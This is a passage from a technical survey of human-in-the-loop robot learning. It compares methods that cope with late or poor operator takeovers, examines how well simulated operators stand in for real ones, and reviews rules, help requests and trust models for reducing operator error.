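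The best value of L was 4, or 0.4 seconds. A larger L covers more of the danger, but a swerve that is right now may be wrong half a second later. PPL still outperformed the other driving methods with errors of up to 25% added to the predictions. Cai and colleagues note that they assume the operator's corrections are optimal and haven't tested the method on a real robot. There, contact between a module and a slot may be much harder to predict than the path of a car.

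*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* relies less on prediction after the takeover. While the operator steers, the policy keeps proposing actions on a fixed schedule, but the robot doesn't carry them out. Training pairs each proposal with what the robot did next in the same situation and favours the latter. If the operator approves of the policy's proposal when handing back control, the algorithm drops that pair. The method avoids guessing which earlier actions were bad, but a very short takeover may fall between two scheduled proposals and produce no pairs.

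### Leaving doubtful steps without a label

Some recent methods don't label steps whose quality is unclear. *ValueFormer* (2026) trains a model to flag failures as they develop. It labels behaviour as bad from 1.5 seconds before the takeover and leaves the period from 5 to 1.5 seconds before it out of that part of the training. The crooked grip, two seconds before the takeover, would fall in the excluded period, so the model wouldn't learn to treat it as either good or bad. To limit the damage from wrong labels, only 20% of the training frames come from takeovers, and the rest come from failures that people marked by hand.

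In attempts with a takeover, *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026) assigns credit or blame for the outcome only to the robot's actions after the last hand-back. A successful rescue therefore doesn't reward the mistake that led to it, and the method doesn't need to estimate how late the operator took over. But if the operator finishes the task themselves, no robot actions follow the takeover, and the outcome teaches the robot nothing about its own behaviour.

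The position of a penalty can matter even after the operator has taken control. *ROVE* places it at the point where the operator has finished adjusting to the robot's posture. In the one task that tested this choice, erasing a whiteboard, moving the penalty to the start of the takeover reduced success from 65% to 50%, because the awkward adjustment then counted as part of the recovery. Placing the penalty slightly too late loses a few good actions, which the researchers consider the safer error.

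### What each method needs to know about the delay

| Method | Information about the delay | What it depends on instead |
|---|---|---|
| LfDI | A grade for each takeover and a limit on how far back to look | Good corrections |
| GAINS | None | A task reward |
| MILE | None | Operators who react to the present state |
| RIFT | None | A useful starting policy |
| PPL | None | Accurate short predictions and good corrections |
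| *ValueFormer* | Two fixed times, 1.5 and 5 seconds | Some failures marked by hand |
| *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* | None | Attempts that the robot finishes itself |

Delays can still harm a method that needs no information about them. MILE is the clearest case, because it treats a slow reaction as a series of approvals. GAINS and RIFT are better protected because each also learns about the task from a source that doesn't depend on when the operator acted. This probably makes GAINS easier to adopt than LfDI for tasks with a reliable success detector, such as seating the memory module. If there is no automatic way to define success but the robot already has a partly working policy, RIFT needs less from the operator than GAINS or LfDI.

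LfDI, GAINS, MILE and RIFT were each tested against older methods such as HG-DAgger and RLIF but never against one another, so these recommendations rest on separate experiments. A direct comparison would need recordings of real takeovers with the start of each error marked. Researchers could then check whether each method identified the action that caused the error, as well as whether the robot succeeded.

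## Learning methods that allow for poor corrective actions

A method that copes with late takeovers can still learn the wrong actions from the corrections that follow. Imitation learning copies the operator's mistakes, while HIL-SERL, which judges actions by the task reward, can take a long time to learn. Several newer methods use corrections to start the robot's learning and then let it depart from them.

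### Following the operator where they are consistent

SiLRI, the method of Zhao and colleagues, decides state by state how closely the policy should follow the operator. It first fits a model of the operator to 20 demonstrations and all the corrections so far. For each state s, the model gives an average action β(s) and a spread σ(s), which is large where the operator acted differently from one time to the next. The policy then tries to earn as much reward as possible while keeping to the limit

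‖π(s) − β(s)‖ ≤ κ · σ(s)

where κ is a constant. While the operator carries the module across the table, the spread is small and the policy has to stay close to what they did. At the rim, where the operator sometimes scrapes and sometimes lifts, the limit is wide and the critic can steer the policy towards lifting.

The algorithm enforces the limit with a Lagrange multiplier λ(s), a weight that a separate network learns for each state. The weight grows while the policy is outside the limit and shrinks towards zero once it is inside. The policy minimises

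1/(λ(s) + 1) · [−Q(s, π(s)) + λ(s) · ‖π(s) − β(s)‖²]

The imitation term gets three quarters of the total weight when λ is 3 and less than a quarter when λ is 0.3. Because λ has no upper bound and training becomes unstable if it grows rapidly, the network that outputs λ has a learning rate one hundredth that of the other networks.

In the version Zhao and colleagues ran, λ grows when the squared distance exceeds 6σ + 0.1. Each of the six components of a movement runs from −1 to 1. With a consistent operator whose spread is 0.05, the policy can differ from the operator by about 0.26 in every component before λ starts to grow. With a spread of 0.3, it can differ by about 0.56. Even a consistent operator therefore leaves the policy some room to correct a small habitual error.

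The operator model can also give a wrong estimate of the spread of the operator's actions. If it trains too long on the same data, its estimate shrinks, and a variable operator appears consistent. Zhao and colleagues therefore update the model only after every 50 new operator actions. The model must also extrapolate to states that only the robot has visited, where it is not guaranteed to predict a large spread.

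### How much SiLRI gains

Zhao and colleagues trained robots on eight tasks. Besides the tasks with the bin lid, T-shaped block, spoon and Chinese knot, the robots opened a cabinet, plugged in a USB connector, moved a piece of bread and folded a rag. They report that SiLRI reached 90% success in at most half the time HIL-SERL needed, saving 18 minutes. On the cabinet task, SiLRI took about 15 minutes, which was about 20 minutes less than HIL-SERL and about 10 minutes less than ConRFT, a method that fine-tunes a vision-language-action model with a fixed imitation weight.

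The researchers changed one part of SiLRI at a time on the bin-lid task to find the source of its gain. Without the imitation term, the policy ended up about as good but took roughly 13 minutes longer. Without the critic, performance dropped sharply. With λ fixed at 0.5, the robot closed the lid by itself after 10 minutes, as quickly as with the full method, but its performance fell when it received more suboptimal corrections.

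The comparison with a fixed imitation weight λ shows that the weight should change, but not that it has to differ between states. In the full method, the average λ rose above 1 early in training and settled at about 0.3. The fixed version lacked this decline over time as well as any variation between states. Zhao and colleagues published only the averages, which don't show whether λ was higher where the operator was consistent. They also didn't test a simple schedule that lowers the weight during the session, which might do just as well.

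They also disturbed the robots by moving the object just before or during contact. The table gives successes out of 15 attempts, first without the disturbance and then with it.

| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | ConRFT | SiLRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a bin lid | 14 → 1 | 14 → 5 | 15 → 7 | 15 → 14 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 8 → 4 | 4 → 3 | 7 → 4 | 10 → 7 |
| Picking up a spoon | 13 → 4 | 7 → 4 | 13 → 9 | 13 → 12 |
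| Hanging a Chinese knot | 8 → 4 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 15 → 8 |

SiLRI's performance dropped most on the knot. The arm usually moved to the knot's new position but then failed to close the gripper. The researchers had trained the gripper by plain behaviour cloning, so, unlike the rest of the system, it only copied people.

### Corrections that lead to safety instead of the goal

Mo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested SiLRI on their own robot in *OHP-RL*. On their hardest task, moving a soft sandbag, SiLRI succeeded 66% of the time, compared with 16% for HIL-SERL and 12% for HG-DAgger. This is useful support because it comes from another laboratory that was promoting a different method.

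The same team found that SiLRI's success rate fell from 66% to 30% when the operator only moved the robot out of danger instead of moving it close to the path it should have taken. An operator who always retreats may be very consistent, so a rule based on the spread of corrections can keep the policy close to those retreats.

OHP-RL, the method of Mo and colleagues, fell only from 68% to 52%. It asks the critic whether the operator's action is still better than what the policy would do now. The answer sets a gate between 0 and 1:

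gate = 1 / (1 + e^−A), where A = Q(s, operator's action) − Q(s, policy's action)

The gate scales a loss that draws the policy towards the operator's action and away from the one they overrode. But with a reward of 1 for success, A stays roughly between −1 and 1, so the gate's target can only range from about 0.27 to 0.73. Even corrections with very low critic scores therefore keep some weight. On the simplest task, pressing a bell, a version with a constant target of 0.5 also succeeded every time, but took 3.0 seconds instead of 2.4. Using the critic to compare actions seems to have improved speed more than reliability on that task.

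An earlier driving method, described in *Toward Human-in-the-loop AI* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2023), filters corrections more strictly. It gives each correction a weight that grows exponentially with the critic's estimate of its advantage over the policy's own action, and it drops corrections with no estimated advantage. The weight also shrinks from one training attempt to the next. The 40 participants included people without a driving licence and people who had not practised on the simulator, and the researchers conclude that the method needs no particular expertise. However, the critic had an easier task than a robot arm's, because the reward depended at every step on the distance to the road edges and to the car in front, whereas the memory-module arm's reward depends only on whether the module is seated.

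### A bonus for corrected steps

Teegavarapu and colleagues designed Q-OIL after finding that most corrections were slower than necessary and many reversed progress on the task. Q-OIL treats corrections as suggestions about where to explore. It adds a small bonus b to the task reward for each step under the operator's control, which makes the policy more likely to try similar actions.

An ordinary critic would carry this bonus back to the actions before the correction. Suppose the bonus is 0.025 per step and the discount factor is 0.99, the values used in the simulated experiments. The arm grips the module crookedly, the operator takes over 20 steps later, and the correction seats the module in 30 steps. If the critic carries the whole correction back to the grip, the bonuses add about 0.53 to the grip's value and the final reward adds about 0.61, for a total of 1.14. A straight grip that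 seats the module 30 steps later without help is worth only 0.74, so the critic would value the crooked grip more highly.

Q-OIL prevents this by training two critics with different targets:

task critic: r + γ Q_task(s′, a′)

optimistic critic: r + b + γ Q_task(s′, a′)

The optimistic critic guides the policy, but it takes its estimate of the next step's value from the task critic, which never receives the bonus. Each corrected step therefore gets its own bonus of 0.025, which doesn't raise the estimated value of the earlier grip. The policy also copies corrections with a low, fixed weight of 0.1.

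The bonus is small enough that a bad correction can still be rated below other actions. In the earlier example, an operator's sideways push let the module slip and raised the remaining distance from 40 steps to 60. This lowers the action's value by about 0.12, far more than the bonus adds. But the bonus would hide a loss of two steps near the goal, and about seven steps with 100 to go, because each step is worth less at that distance.

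Teegavarapu and colleagues tested the design in a 20-by-20 grid that a program had to cross while a noisy expert intervened. The program reached the goal with two critics, but with one, the bonus spread to all the visited squares and the program got stuck. In simulated manipulation, Q-OIL worked about equally well with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, while the one-critic version failed at the high end of that range.

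They also argue that the bonus fades by itself because corrections become rarer as the robot improves. This is only partly right. Old corrections stay in the replay buffer with their bonus attached, and the critic's estimate for such an action comes down only when the robot repeats the action on its own and receives no bonus.

### Q-OIL on real robots

One person supervised the training of Q-OIL and several other methods on a single real robot arm, using three tasks: putting a pen in a bowl, unbuttoning a shirt and inserting a peg. Q-OIL's reported success rates were 10 to 50% higher than those of the other methods, and the operator did almost 30% less work with it. Each test had only 10 to 20 attempts. Having the same person supervise every method makes the comparison fairer, but an operator who knows which method is running may correct some methods more carefully than others.

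The researchers then used Q-OIL to improve a pretrained vision-language-action model on a two-armed robot. They fine-tuned the model on 25 demonstrations, froze it, and trained a second, smaller policy to make limited adjustments to its movements. To isolate the effect of the bonus, they compared this system with the same system without it.

| | Bottle into a backpack's side pocket | Pouring coffee beans into a beaker |
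|---|---|---|
| Full task completed, with bonus | 50% of 30 attempts | 70% of 10 attempts |
| Full task completed, without bonus | 0% of 30 attempts | 30% of 10 attempts |
| Training steps under the operator's control, with bonus | 18.1% | 10.7% |
| Training steps under the operator's control, without bonus | 25.2% | 23.8% |

Both versions learned the first part of each task, picking up the bottle or handing over the test tube, but differed on the hard part that followed. Teegavarapu and colleagues hypothesise that the bonus led the robot to practise near the operator's movements during that part.

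The gap in the backpack task is too large to come from luck in the test attempts. The gap in the coffee task could come from luck, since two policies that both succeed half the time would differ by at least four successes in about 12% of such tests. Variation between training runs could also explain part of the gap in either task. The backpack figures appear to come from one run per method, with 17 takeovers for Q-OIL and 36 for the comparison method, so a few good or bad corrections could have had a large effect.

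### Learning from the better recoveries

*ROVE* addresses poor corrections on a humanoid robot, where even skilled operators hesitate after a takeover. In its experiments, the policy trained with HG-DAgger performed worse on both tasks than the policy trained only on demonstrations, and it often moved hesitantly, as the operators had.

The method trains a critic to estimate a state's value from its better outcomes rather than its average outcome. Training weights each error by τ when the outcome is better than the estimate and by 1 − τ when it is worse. Suppose operators need 40 steps to recover from a jam half the time and 100 steps the other half, and each step subtracts one point. The average value is −70, but with τ at 0.9 the estimate settles at −46. A hesitant recovery that takes 60 steps scores −60, which is better than the average but worse than the estimate, so the robot learns not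 to imitate it.

The drawback is that the critic can't distinguish skill from luck, so if a clumsy grab occasionally works, the high estimate will reflect those lucky attempts.

The critic also learns from videos of people doing the task with their own hands. The videos don't need to include robot actions, because the critic estimates only how far the task has progressed. Without the videos, it scored a half-erased whiteboard too highly. Over three rounds of practice and correction, success rose from 45% to 80% at erasing the whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread in a toaster.

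### Comparing one correction with another

An operator who steers badly may still be able to say which of two corrections was better. Xue, An and Yan base AGSA, the method in *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, on this idea. A separate program, the gating agent, monitors the robot and calls the operator when it predicts trouble. The operator says whether the call was justified, steers for a few steps, and then says whether this correction was better than the previous one.

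AGSA turns the comparisons into a learned reward with the same formula that LfDI uses for its segments. This reward and the operator's judgments of the calls train only the gating agent. The robot learns from RLIF's penalty, applied to its last action before each call. It never trains on the operator's movements, so it can't learn bad habits from poor steering, though poor steering can still leave it in an awkward position.

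Xue and colleagues tested AGSA on simulated walking robots. The teachers were programs that performed at about 20%, 50% and 100% of the best possible level. The table shows final scores averaged over the three teachers.

| Method | One-legged hopper | Two-legged walker | Two-legged runner |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | 43 | 30 | 34 |
| RLIF | 92 | 83 | 16 |
| AGSA | 94 | 118 | 87 |
| AGSA without comparisons | 72 | 36 | 83 |
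| AGSA without verdicts on the calls | 82 | 100 | 85 |

The comparisons matter a lot for the hopper and walker. But the simulated teachers compared corrections using the true reward, so even teachers with poor control skills judged them perfectly. The experiment therefore builds in Xue and colleagues' assumption that people judge accurately.

They also prove that the robot's final performance is at worst the operator's own performance minus

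4ε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest error in the learned reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, even an error of 0.01 makes this term 400. If the reward is at most 1 per step, no policy can score above 100, so the guarantee says nothing unless the reward is accurate to within 0.0025 in every situation.

Their test with people is better evidence. Students with little or no experience of a driving simulator supervised a simulated car, and the researchers added random control delays. AGSA's car completed 40% of test drives, compared with 19% for RLIF and 17% for Proxy Value Propagation. The students had to watch or steer for 7,900 steps instead of 20,000. However, AGSA's car had more safety violations per test drive than RLIF's (5.8 against 3.9), although it may have driven further before each drive ended.

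### Several teachers of unequal skill

AGSA works with one person at a time. When several people correct the same robot, the algorithm also has to handle the differences between them. If two teachers prefer different but equally good actions, a policy that imitates both learns an average that matches neither. *Active Imitation Learning from Multiple Non-Deterministic Teachers* (2020) points out that such a policy also looks very uncertain, even though either action would be fine, so a robot that asks for help whenever it is uncertain would ask unnecessarily. The paper's method instead decides when to ask by predicting future progress on the task.

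SiLRI would also misinterpret the corrections of two such teachers, because their pooled corrections vary widely even if each person is consistent. It would rightly loosen its constraint on the policy, but the remaining constraint would still pull the policy towards the average of their corrections.

Other methods treat corrections as approximate. *From Action Labels to Sets* (Li, 2025) uses each correction to define a set of acceptable actions that contains the right one, and narrows the set as more corrections arrive. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) assumes that the teacher may have meant an action near the recorded one. A parameter Δ sets how far apart the two can be, with low values for experts and high ones for beginners. The method worked with data from several people of varying skill, but it has trouble when teachers have different goals, not just different styles. A single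 Δ also can't suit both an expert and a beginner who share a robot, unless the algorithm can identify who is steering.

One person's skill can also differ between parts of a task. *The intrinsic motivation of reinforcement and imitation learning for sequential tasks* (2024) suggests that a robot should learn which teacher is best for each outcome. Suppose one operator grips the module well 90% of the time but inserts it successfully only 50% of the time, and another has the reverse success rates. Learning both stages from either operator gives a 45% chance of success, while learning the grip from the first and the insertion from the second gives 81%. However, the robot needs a separate success signal for each stage to find out which operator is better at it.

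Many methods for uneven data filter or reweight a fixed set of recordings. According to *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning*, these methods fail when new strategies arrive gradually and the policy is retrained after each batch of recordings, as happens when operators work in shifts.

### Where the success signal comes from

SiLRI, OHP-RL, Q-OIL and *ROVE* can all stop following a poor correction once a critic learns from the reward that something else works better. People usually supply the reward too, by recording the examples that train the success classifier and often by fixing its mistakes.

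Zhao and colleagues note that a success classifier with 95% precision before training can still make many errors once the robot starts exploring. Their operator flags each wrong classification with a foot pedal, and the classifier retrains on the new label. The algorithm therefore learns to discount the operator's steering but still relies on the same person to judge success.

Random mistakes in that role do limited harm. If f is the share of failures that the system reports as successes and m the share of successes it misses, a policy that truly succeeds with probability p appears to succeed with probability

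f + (1 − f − m) · p

As long as f and m add up to less than 1, a better policy still gets a higher score, though the differences between scores shrink and learning takes longer.

Errors that depend on the situation are worse. Suppose a half-seated module looks seated in the wrist camera's image, and the classifier accepts it 70% of the time. A policy that always stops halfway then scores 0.7 and beats one that seats the module properly in 60% of attempts. The critic would also undervalue an operator who pushes the module all the way in, because the extra steps appear to gain nothing. In SiLRI, the critic has the most influence where the operator is least consistent. In this task, that region is likely to be the last few millimetres, where seated and half-seated modules look most alike.

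Dropping the task reward has not worked well either. In tests by Mo and colleagues, HACO, which learns only from takeovers, succeeded in 0%, 6% and 4% of attempts on the three tasks. Their own method's success rate on the bell task fell from 100% to 34% when they removed the part that learns from reward. AGSA needs no task reward, but the operator must make accurate comparisons throughout training.

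Judging success is still much easier than steering. The operator judges each attempt once, usually with the object at rest, instead of making hundreds of movements under time pressure. Some tasks are harder to judge than others. Mo and colleagues found that tasks with a clearly recognisable end state tended to reach higher success rates, and those with ambiguous outcomes were harder to learn reliably. It is clear whether a memory module is seated, but Teegavarapu and colleagues had to define success at pouring as getting at least half of the coffee beans into the beaker, and it is not obvious when a rag is folded well enough.

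## Simulated operators and how far they resemble real ones

In many of the experiments described so far, a program acted as the operator, mainly to save time. To compare learning methods in simulation, Teegavarapu and colleagues trained each one three times on each of three tasks, for 100,000 steps per run. At ten actions a second, a person would have to watch each run for nearly three hours, and comparing seven methods would take about 175 hours. A program can supervise every run and always follows the same rule.

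The risk of testing with a simulated operator is that a method may do well because it suits the program. A simulated operator needs a rule for when to take over and a source of corrections, and researchers have combined these in different ways.

| Experiments | What decides when to take over | What supplies the corrections |
|---|---|---|
| RLIF | A random rule or an action-based rule | Policies scoring from about 10% to 110% of a reference |
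| MILE | MILE's own model of the operator | A trained expert policy |
| GAINS | A person | Trained policies |
| Q-OIL | A random, action-based or progress-based rule | A half-trained policy |

### Rules for taking over

A random operator takes over with the same probability at every step, so its takeovers carry no information about the robot's mistakes, and it mainly serves as a baseline. Teegavarapu and colleagues set this probability to 8.4%, the rate at which their human participants intervened.

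An action-based operator is likely to take over when a reference critic rates the robot's current action clearly below the operator's own. For RLIF's simulated operators, Luo and colleagues used the rule from their proof, with a takeover probability β of about 0.95 for a bad action and 1 − β otherwise. Such an operator is almost never late, because it lets three bad actions in a row pass only about once in 8,000 times. It also takes over at about 5% of the steps where the robot's action is fine. If each takeover lasted ten steps, the operator would control a flawless robot about a third of the time.

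Real operators seem to reduce their control much more than simulated ones as training proceeds. In *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* (2026), people controlled roughly 15 to 20% of steps early in training and 0 to 3% near the end. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may not fully represent people, so they also tested RLIF with a human operator. The test showed that RLIF can learn from a person, but it didn't measure how closely the person's timing followed the rule.

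A progress-based simulated operator checks the last several steps and becomes more likely to take over if the robot has moved further from completing the task. Teegavarapu and colleagues built theirs after finding that people step in when progress stalls.

### Where the corrections come from

An expert policy is the simplest way to choose the simulated operator's actions after a takeover, but it makes methods that copy the operator look better than they are. Luo and colleagues made weaker operators by training policies on only part of the available data. Teegavarapu and colleagues stopped training a policy when it succeeded in about 50 to 70% of attempts, which matched the success rates in their experiments with people.

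A simulated operator can have the same success rate as a person and still fail in different ways. People often follow a different strategy from the robot's, but a half-trained policy used as the simulated operator may well share the robot's strategy if the two come from similar learning algorithms. The simulation may therefore leave out much of the conflict between the operator's strategy and the robot's.

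The length of each correction is also artificial, because the program draws it at random from the shortest 75% of the human corrections. The program may therefore let go halfway through lifting the module, whereas a person hands back control when the module is straight. The simulation leaves out the longest human corrections, which can make a critic overestimate the value of the states involved.

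GAINS keeps the real variation in timing, because a person decides when to take over.

### Fitting the progress model

The progress model of Teegavarapu and colleagues gives the probability of a takeover at time t as

α if V*(s at time t) − V*(s at time t − k) < δ, and β otherwise

Progress is again measured as the change in the reference policy's value over the last k steps, and δ is the threshold for poor progress. Unlike in the action-based rule, β is the chance of a takeover when progress is acceptable.

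To choose k and δ, the researchers tried every window from 1 to 32 steps with thresholds between −0.5 and 0.5. They kept the pair with the highest F1 score, which combines precision (the share of predicted interventions that really happened) with recall (the share of real interventions that the rule predicted):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Accuracy would have been a poor measure, because a rule that never predicts an intervention is right about 92% of the time. The model used a single setting, fitted across all participants and tasks, so that it could transfer to new tasks.

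The best window was nine steps and the best threshold −0.158. The negative threshold is surprising in a model of stalled progress, because a robot that stands still has a value change of zero and passes the test. With a discount factor of 0.99, an arm 100 good steps from finishing would count as making poor progress only if it fell back to about 156 steps away within nine steps. An arm more than about 184 steps away could never fail the test, because its value is already below 0.158. If the critic's values follow this scale, the simulated operator reacts to sharp setbacks such as a dropped object but treats a module jammed against the rim as normal.

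The paper's fitted probabilities, 0.599 for α and 0.377 for β, are also puzzling. If these are probabilities per step, the program would take over within about three steps on average even when the robot is doing well. People intervened far less often. Either the two values refer to something other than a single step, or the simulated operators intervened much more often than the real ones.

### What the prediction test shows

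In the held-out test described earlier, the progress rule had a precision of 0.175 and a recall of 0.606, compared with 0.114 and 0.449 for the action-based rule. The table gives the equivalent counts for 10,000 steps, assuming people intervened at about 840 of them.

| Rule | Interventions predicted | Predictions that were right | Real interventions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 840 | 70 | 770 |
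| Action-based | 3,310 | 380 | 460 |
| Progress-based | 2,900 | 510 | 330 |

The progress rule is the best of the three, with an F1 score of 0.27 against 0.18 for the action-based rule. But neither is far above the 0.15 that always predicting an intervention would score, regardless of what the robot does.

More than four in five of the progress rule's predictions were wrong. A program that took over whenever the rule fired would do so at 29% of steps, about three and a half times as often as the participants did. From the counts above, a program that took over at random, 17.5% of the time when the rule fired and 4.6% of the time otherwise, would intervene as often as people did. It would still choose the wrong moment in most cases.

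Some of these errors may be minor. If the arm drops the module and the operator reacts half a second later, a step-by-step comparison counts the rule's predictions during that delay as false alarms, although the rule identified the right event. Scoring each event with a tolerance of a second or two would separate differences in timing from real mistakes.

Precision also depends on how often people intervene. The rule caught 61% of interventions and gave a false alarm at about 26% of the other steps. If those rates stayed the same, its precision would be 37% early in training, with people intervening at 20% of steps, and under 5% late in training, with people intervening at 2%.

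### The ranking test

A simulated operator that gets individual moments wrong could still correctly show which learning method is best. To test this, Teegavarapu and colleagues had four people supervise the training of six methods on two simulated tasks, lifting a cube and moving a can, which gave 48 runs. The methods were Q-OIL, Q-OIL without imitation of corrections, ordinary reinforcement learning combined with imitation, HG-DAgger, HIL-SERL and RLIF. The researchers ranked the methods by final success rate, repeated the training with each of the three simulated operators and compared the rankings.

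They measured agreement with the Spearman correlation, which for n methods is

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a method's two ranks. The progress model reproduced the human ranking exactly, for a correlation of 1. It agreed with the human ranking better than the other two simulated operators did.

The 720 possible rankings of the six methods weren't equally plausible, so a perfect match by luck was more likely than one in 720. HIL-SERL and RLIF both failed to learn in the time available, and any reasonable simulation would probably put them near the bottom. Two of the other methods are versions of Q-OIL, and a third is Q-OIL with the bonus set to zero. If the only real uncertainty is the order within three pairs of similar methods, the chance of a perfect match by luck is one in eight.

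The human ranking is uncertain too. It rests on eight runs per method, and two methods with similar success rates could easily swap ranks if four other people repeated the study. Even an ideal simulation would therefore sometimes disagree with the human ranking. Ranks also leave out the size of the differences, so a simulation could get the order right while greatly exaggerating one method's lead.

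Both tasks come from robomimic, which also supplied the three tasks used to fit the model, so the match is weak evidence that the model transfers to other tasks. Ranking methods from several teams on tasks not used in the fitting would give stronger evidence, provided there were enough human runs to show which differences are reliable.

### How the choice of operator changes the winner

In the same experiments, HIL-SERL did better with random takeovers than with action-based ones, which favoured HG-DAgger. This may be because an action-based operator corrects the robot as soon as it errs, which gives an imitation method like HG-DAgger examples where it needs them. Random takeovers spread good actions over the whole task, which may help HIL-SERL's critic learn.

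Luo and colleagues' results contain a similar reversal. With a strong simulated operator on the pen-turning task, RLIF scored 88 with action-based takeovers, and HG-DAgger scored 73 with an operator that took over when the robot's action differed too much from the operator's. With random takeovers, RLIF fell to 43 and HG-DAgger scored 74. On the two-legged walker, HG-DAgger scored 113 under random takeovers and RLIF scored 107. In those runs, however, HG-DAgger's operator had an 85% chance of taking over at each step, so HG-DAgger had far more expert data than a human supervisor would normally provide.

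Researchers often test a method on a simulated operator that follows the method's own assumptions, as Korkmaz and Bıyık did with MILE. RLIF clearly outperformed imitation learning in its designers' simulations, but Korkmaz and Bıyık found it unreliable with their simulated operator, perhaps because it had too little data. They had tuned that operator to intervene less than 30% of the time, while their human participants intervened about 30 to 40% of the time.

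### What the models leave out

The three rules used to simulate operators in the Q-OIL experiments stay the same throughout a session, so they don't model fatigue, growing skill at spotting the robot's faults or growing trust in the robot. The simulated operator also gets value estimates directly from a reference critic, while a person has to judge progress from camera images.

Trust is the easiest of these to add, because researchers have modelled it for supervisors of other robots. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) updates trust after each event in a table-clearing task:

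new trust = a × old trust + b + random variation

The values of a and b depend on whether the robot succeeded, the robot failed or the person intervened. In the fitted model, trust gradually rose as people watched successes and fell when they saw failures. *Trust-Aware Planning* (2021) assumes that trust determines how often a supervisor monitors the robot, and that a less trusting supervisor stops it sooner. In the progress model, a similar assumption could lower δ as trust grows, so that a trusted robot could lose more progress before the operator intervened.

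Simulated operators could also account for attention. *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (2024) predicts when a supervisor will interrupt a robot from their trust in the robot and their engagement in a second task. It also found that trust fell after the supervisor interrupted the robot. If the same happens during training, a needless takeover could make another more likely.

An ordinary training log isn't enough to fit such effects, because it mixes them with practice, fatigue and the robot's own improvement. Researchers could save several versions of the policy and show them to different operators in different orders. If operators take over later when a version appears at the end of a session than when it appears near the start, the robot's improvement can't be the reason. Trust ratings and the rest breaks suggested earlier would then help to separate the remaining causes.

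The data must also include enough failures, with the start of each error marked. Estimating a miss rate of about 20% to within 10 percentage points takes around 60 failures for each operator. At one failure every 25 minutes, as in the earlier example of a nearly trained robot, collecting them would take 25 hours per person. Researchers would therefore have to insert known failures into the session, rarely enough that operators don't start to expect them.

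A single setting fitted to eight participants describes an average operator who may not resemble any of them. Modelling the differences between people requires enough comparable data from each person. In the tunnel study by Jiang and colleagues, the timings are comparable because everyone watched the same recorded runs, but four missions per person are too few to fit a separate model for each.

*Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) uses a study of 51 participants to fit models for individuals, for three groups and for the whole population. The group models are a compromise between the other two. The paper classes the trust dynamics of about 59% of participants as ambivalent, 33% as pessimistic and 8% as optimistic. Researchers could group robot operators similarly, perhaps into patient, hasty and inattentive ones, then test each learning method on all three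 groups to see whether its ranking holds.

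## Reducing operator error through rules, help requests, feedback and rest

The learning methods described so far are designed to limit the damage from operator mistakes. A team can also try to reduce those mistakes by changing the operator's job, for example by writing down when to take over, having the robot call for help, or scheduling breaks. Better takeovers and corrections may produce a better policy, but most studies of these measures do not evaluate the resulting policy.

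### A written rule for taking over

Novices tend to step in early, and even one person's timing varies when they watch the same failure twice, so a written rule might make takeovers more regular. The instruction that Zhao and colleagues gave their operators, to hold back when the arm first strays badly, belongs to a procedure with four steps:

1. In the first three to five attempts, take over and complete the task.
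2. When the robot first strays badly, leave it alone until time runs out.
3. If it strays badly twice in the same place, take over in the next attempt at the point where the straying begins.
4. After five failures in a row, carry out the whole of the next attempt by hand.

In their experience, stepping in at every minor mistake slows training, partly because the robot comes to rely on the help. Frequent takeovers also leave it little time to find out where its own actions lead, since a real arm moves slowly and has a lot of space to explore. They saw the strongest effect with HIL-SERL and ConRFT, whose critics need the robot's own experience to estimate values accurately.

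Their reward scheme gives 10 points for success and −0.05 for every other step, with a discount factor of 0.97. Suppose the arm starts to stray 20 steps into a 90-step attempt to close the bin lid. If the operator takes over at once and closes the lid in 30 steps, the discounted return from that moment is about 3.2. If the arm carries on alone and fails to close the lid before time runs out, the return is about −1.5. A critic trained only on rescues has no data on that failure, so it may rate the straying too highly.

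The reasoning is plausible, but the experiments don't test it, because Zhao and colleagues used the same procedure for every method and never compared it with another rule or with no rule. The closest evidence comes from Spencer and colleagues, whose simulated car learned best when the expert tolerated a moderate amount of bad driving. That supports some patience, but it doesn't show that two deviations or five failures are the right numbers.

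Zhao and colleagues also concede that people can't follow the procedure strictly. The operator has to remember where the arm went wrong last time, count failures, and judge when the arm has strayed badly. Software could count the failures and show where the arm went wrong, but operators might still disagree about that judgment.

### How a robot decides to ask

The operator has to watch constantly to follow such a rule. Under robot-gated control, the robot calls them instead.

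Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, had the robot ask for help in states that were either unfamiliar or risky. They judged unfamiliarity by how much several copies of the policy disagreed. For risk, they trained a critic to estimate the discounted chance that the robot would complete the task:

risk = 1 − Q(s, a)

The two tests catch different problems. After a few hundred attempts, the rim of the memory slot is familiar and the copies may agree there, but the robot can still be likely to fail.

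The supervisor chooses a budget, say 1% of steps, and the algorithm sets each threshold so that 1% of the states the robot has visited exceed it. Either test can trigger a request, so together they can flag up to 2% of those states.

Hoque and colleagues also count the effort of switching between tasks:

burden = number of requests × (switching time + length of each intervention)

If switching takes the equivalent of 20 steps, ten interventions of 5 steps take 250 steps in total. Four interventions of 15 steps take only 140, although the operator steers for longer. The algorithm therefore makes it harder for the robot to regain control than to keep it. The robot resumes control only when its action is close to the operator's and its risk is below the median for the states it has visited.

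*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) describes a method that trains a critic to imitate a person's decisions to take over, so the robot requests help less often as the policy improves. In simulated driving and grid-world tasks, the method reached near-optimal success with fewer interventions than earlier human-gated and robot-gated methods. The tests involved no real people. A critic trained on real takeovers would probably learn people's delays too, and the robot would then ask for help late.

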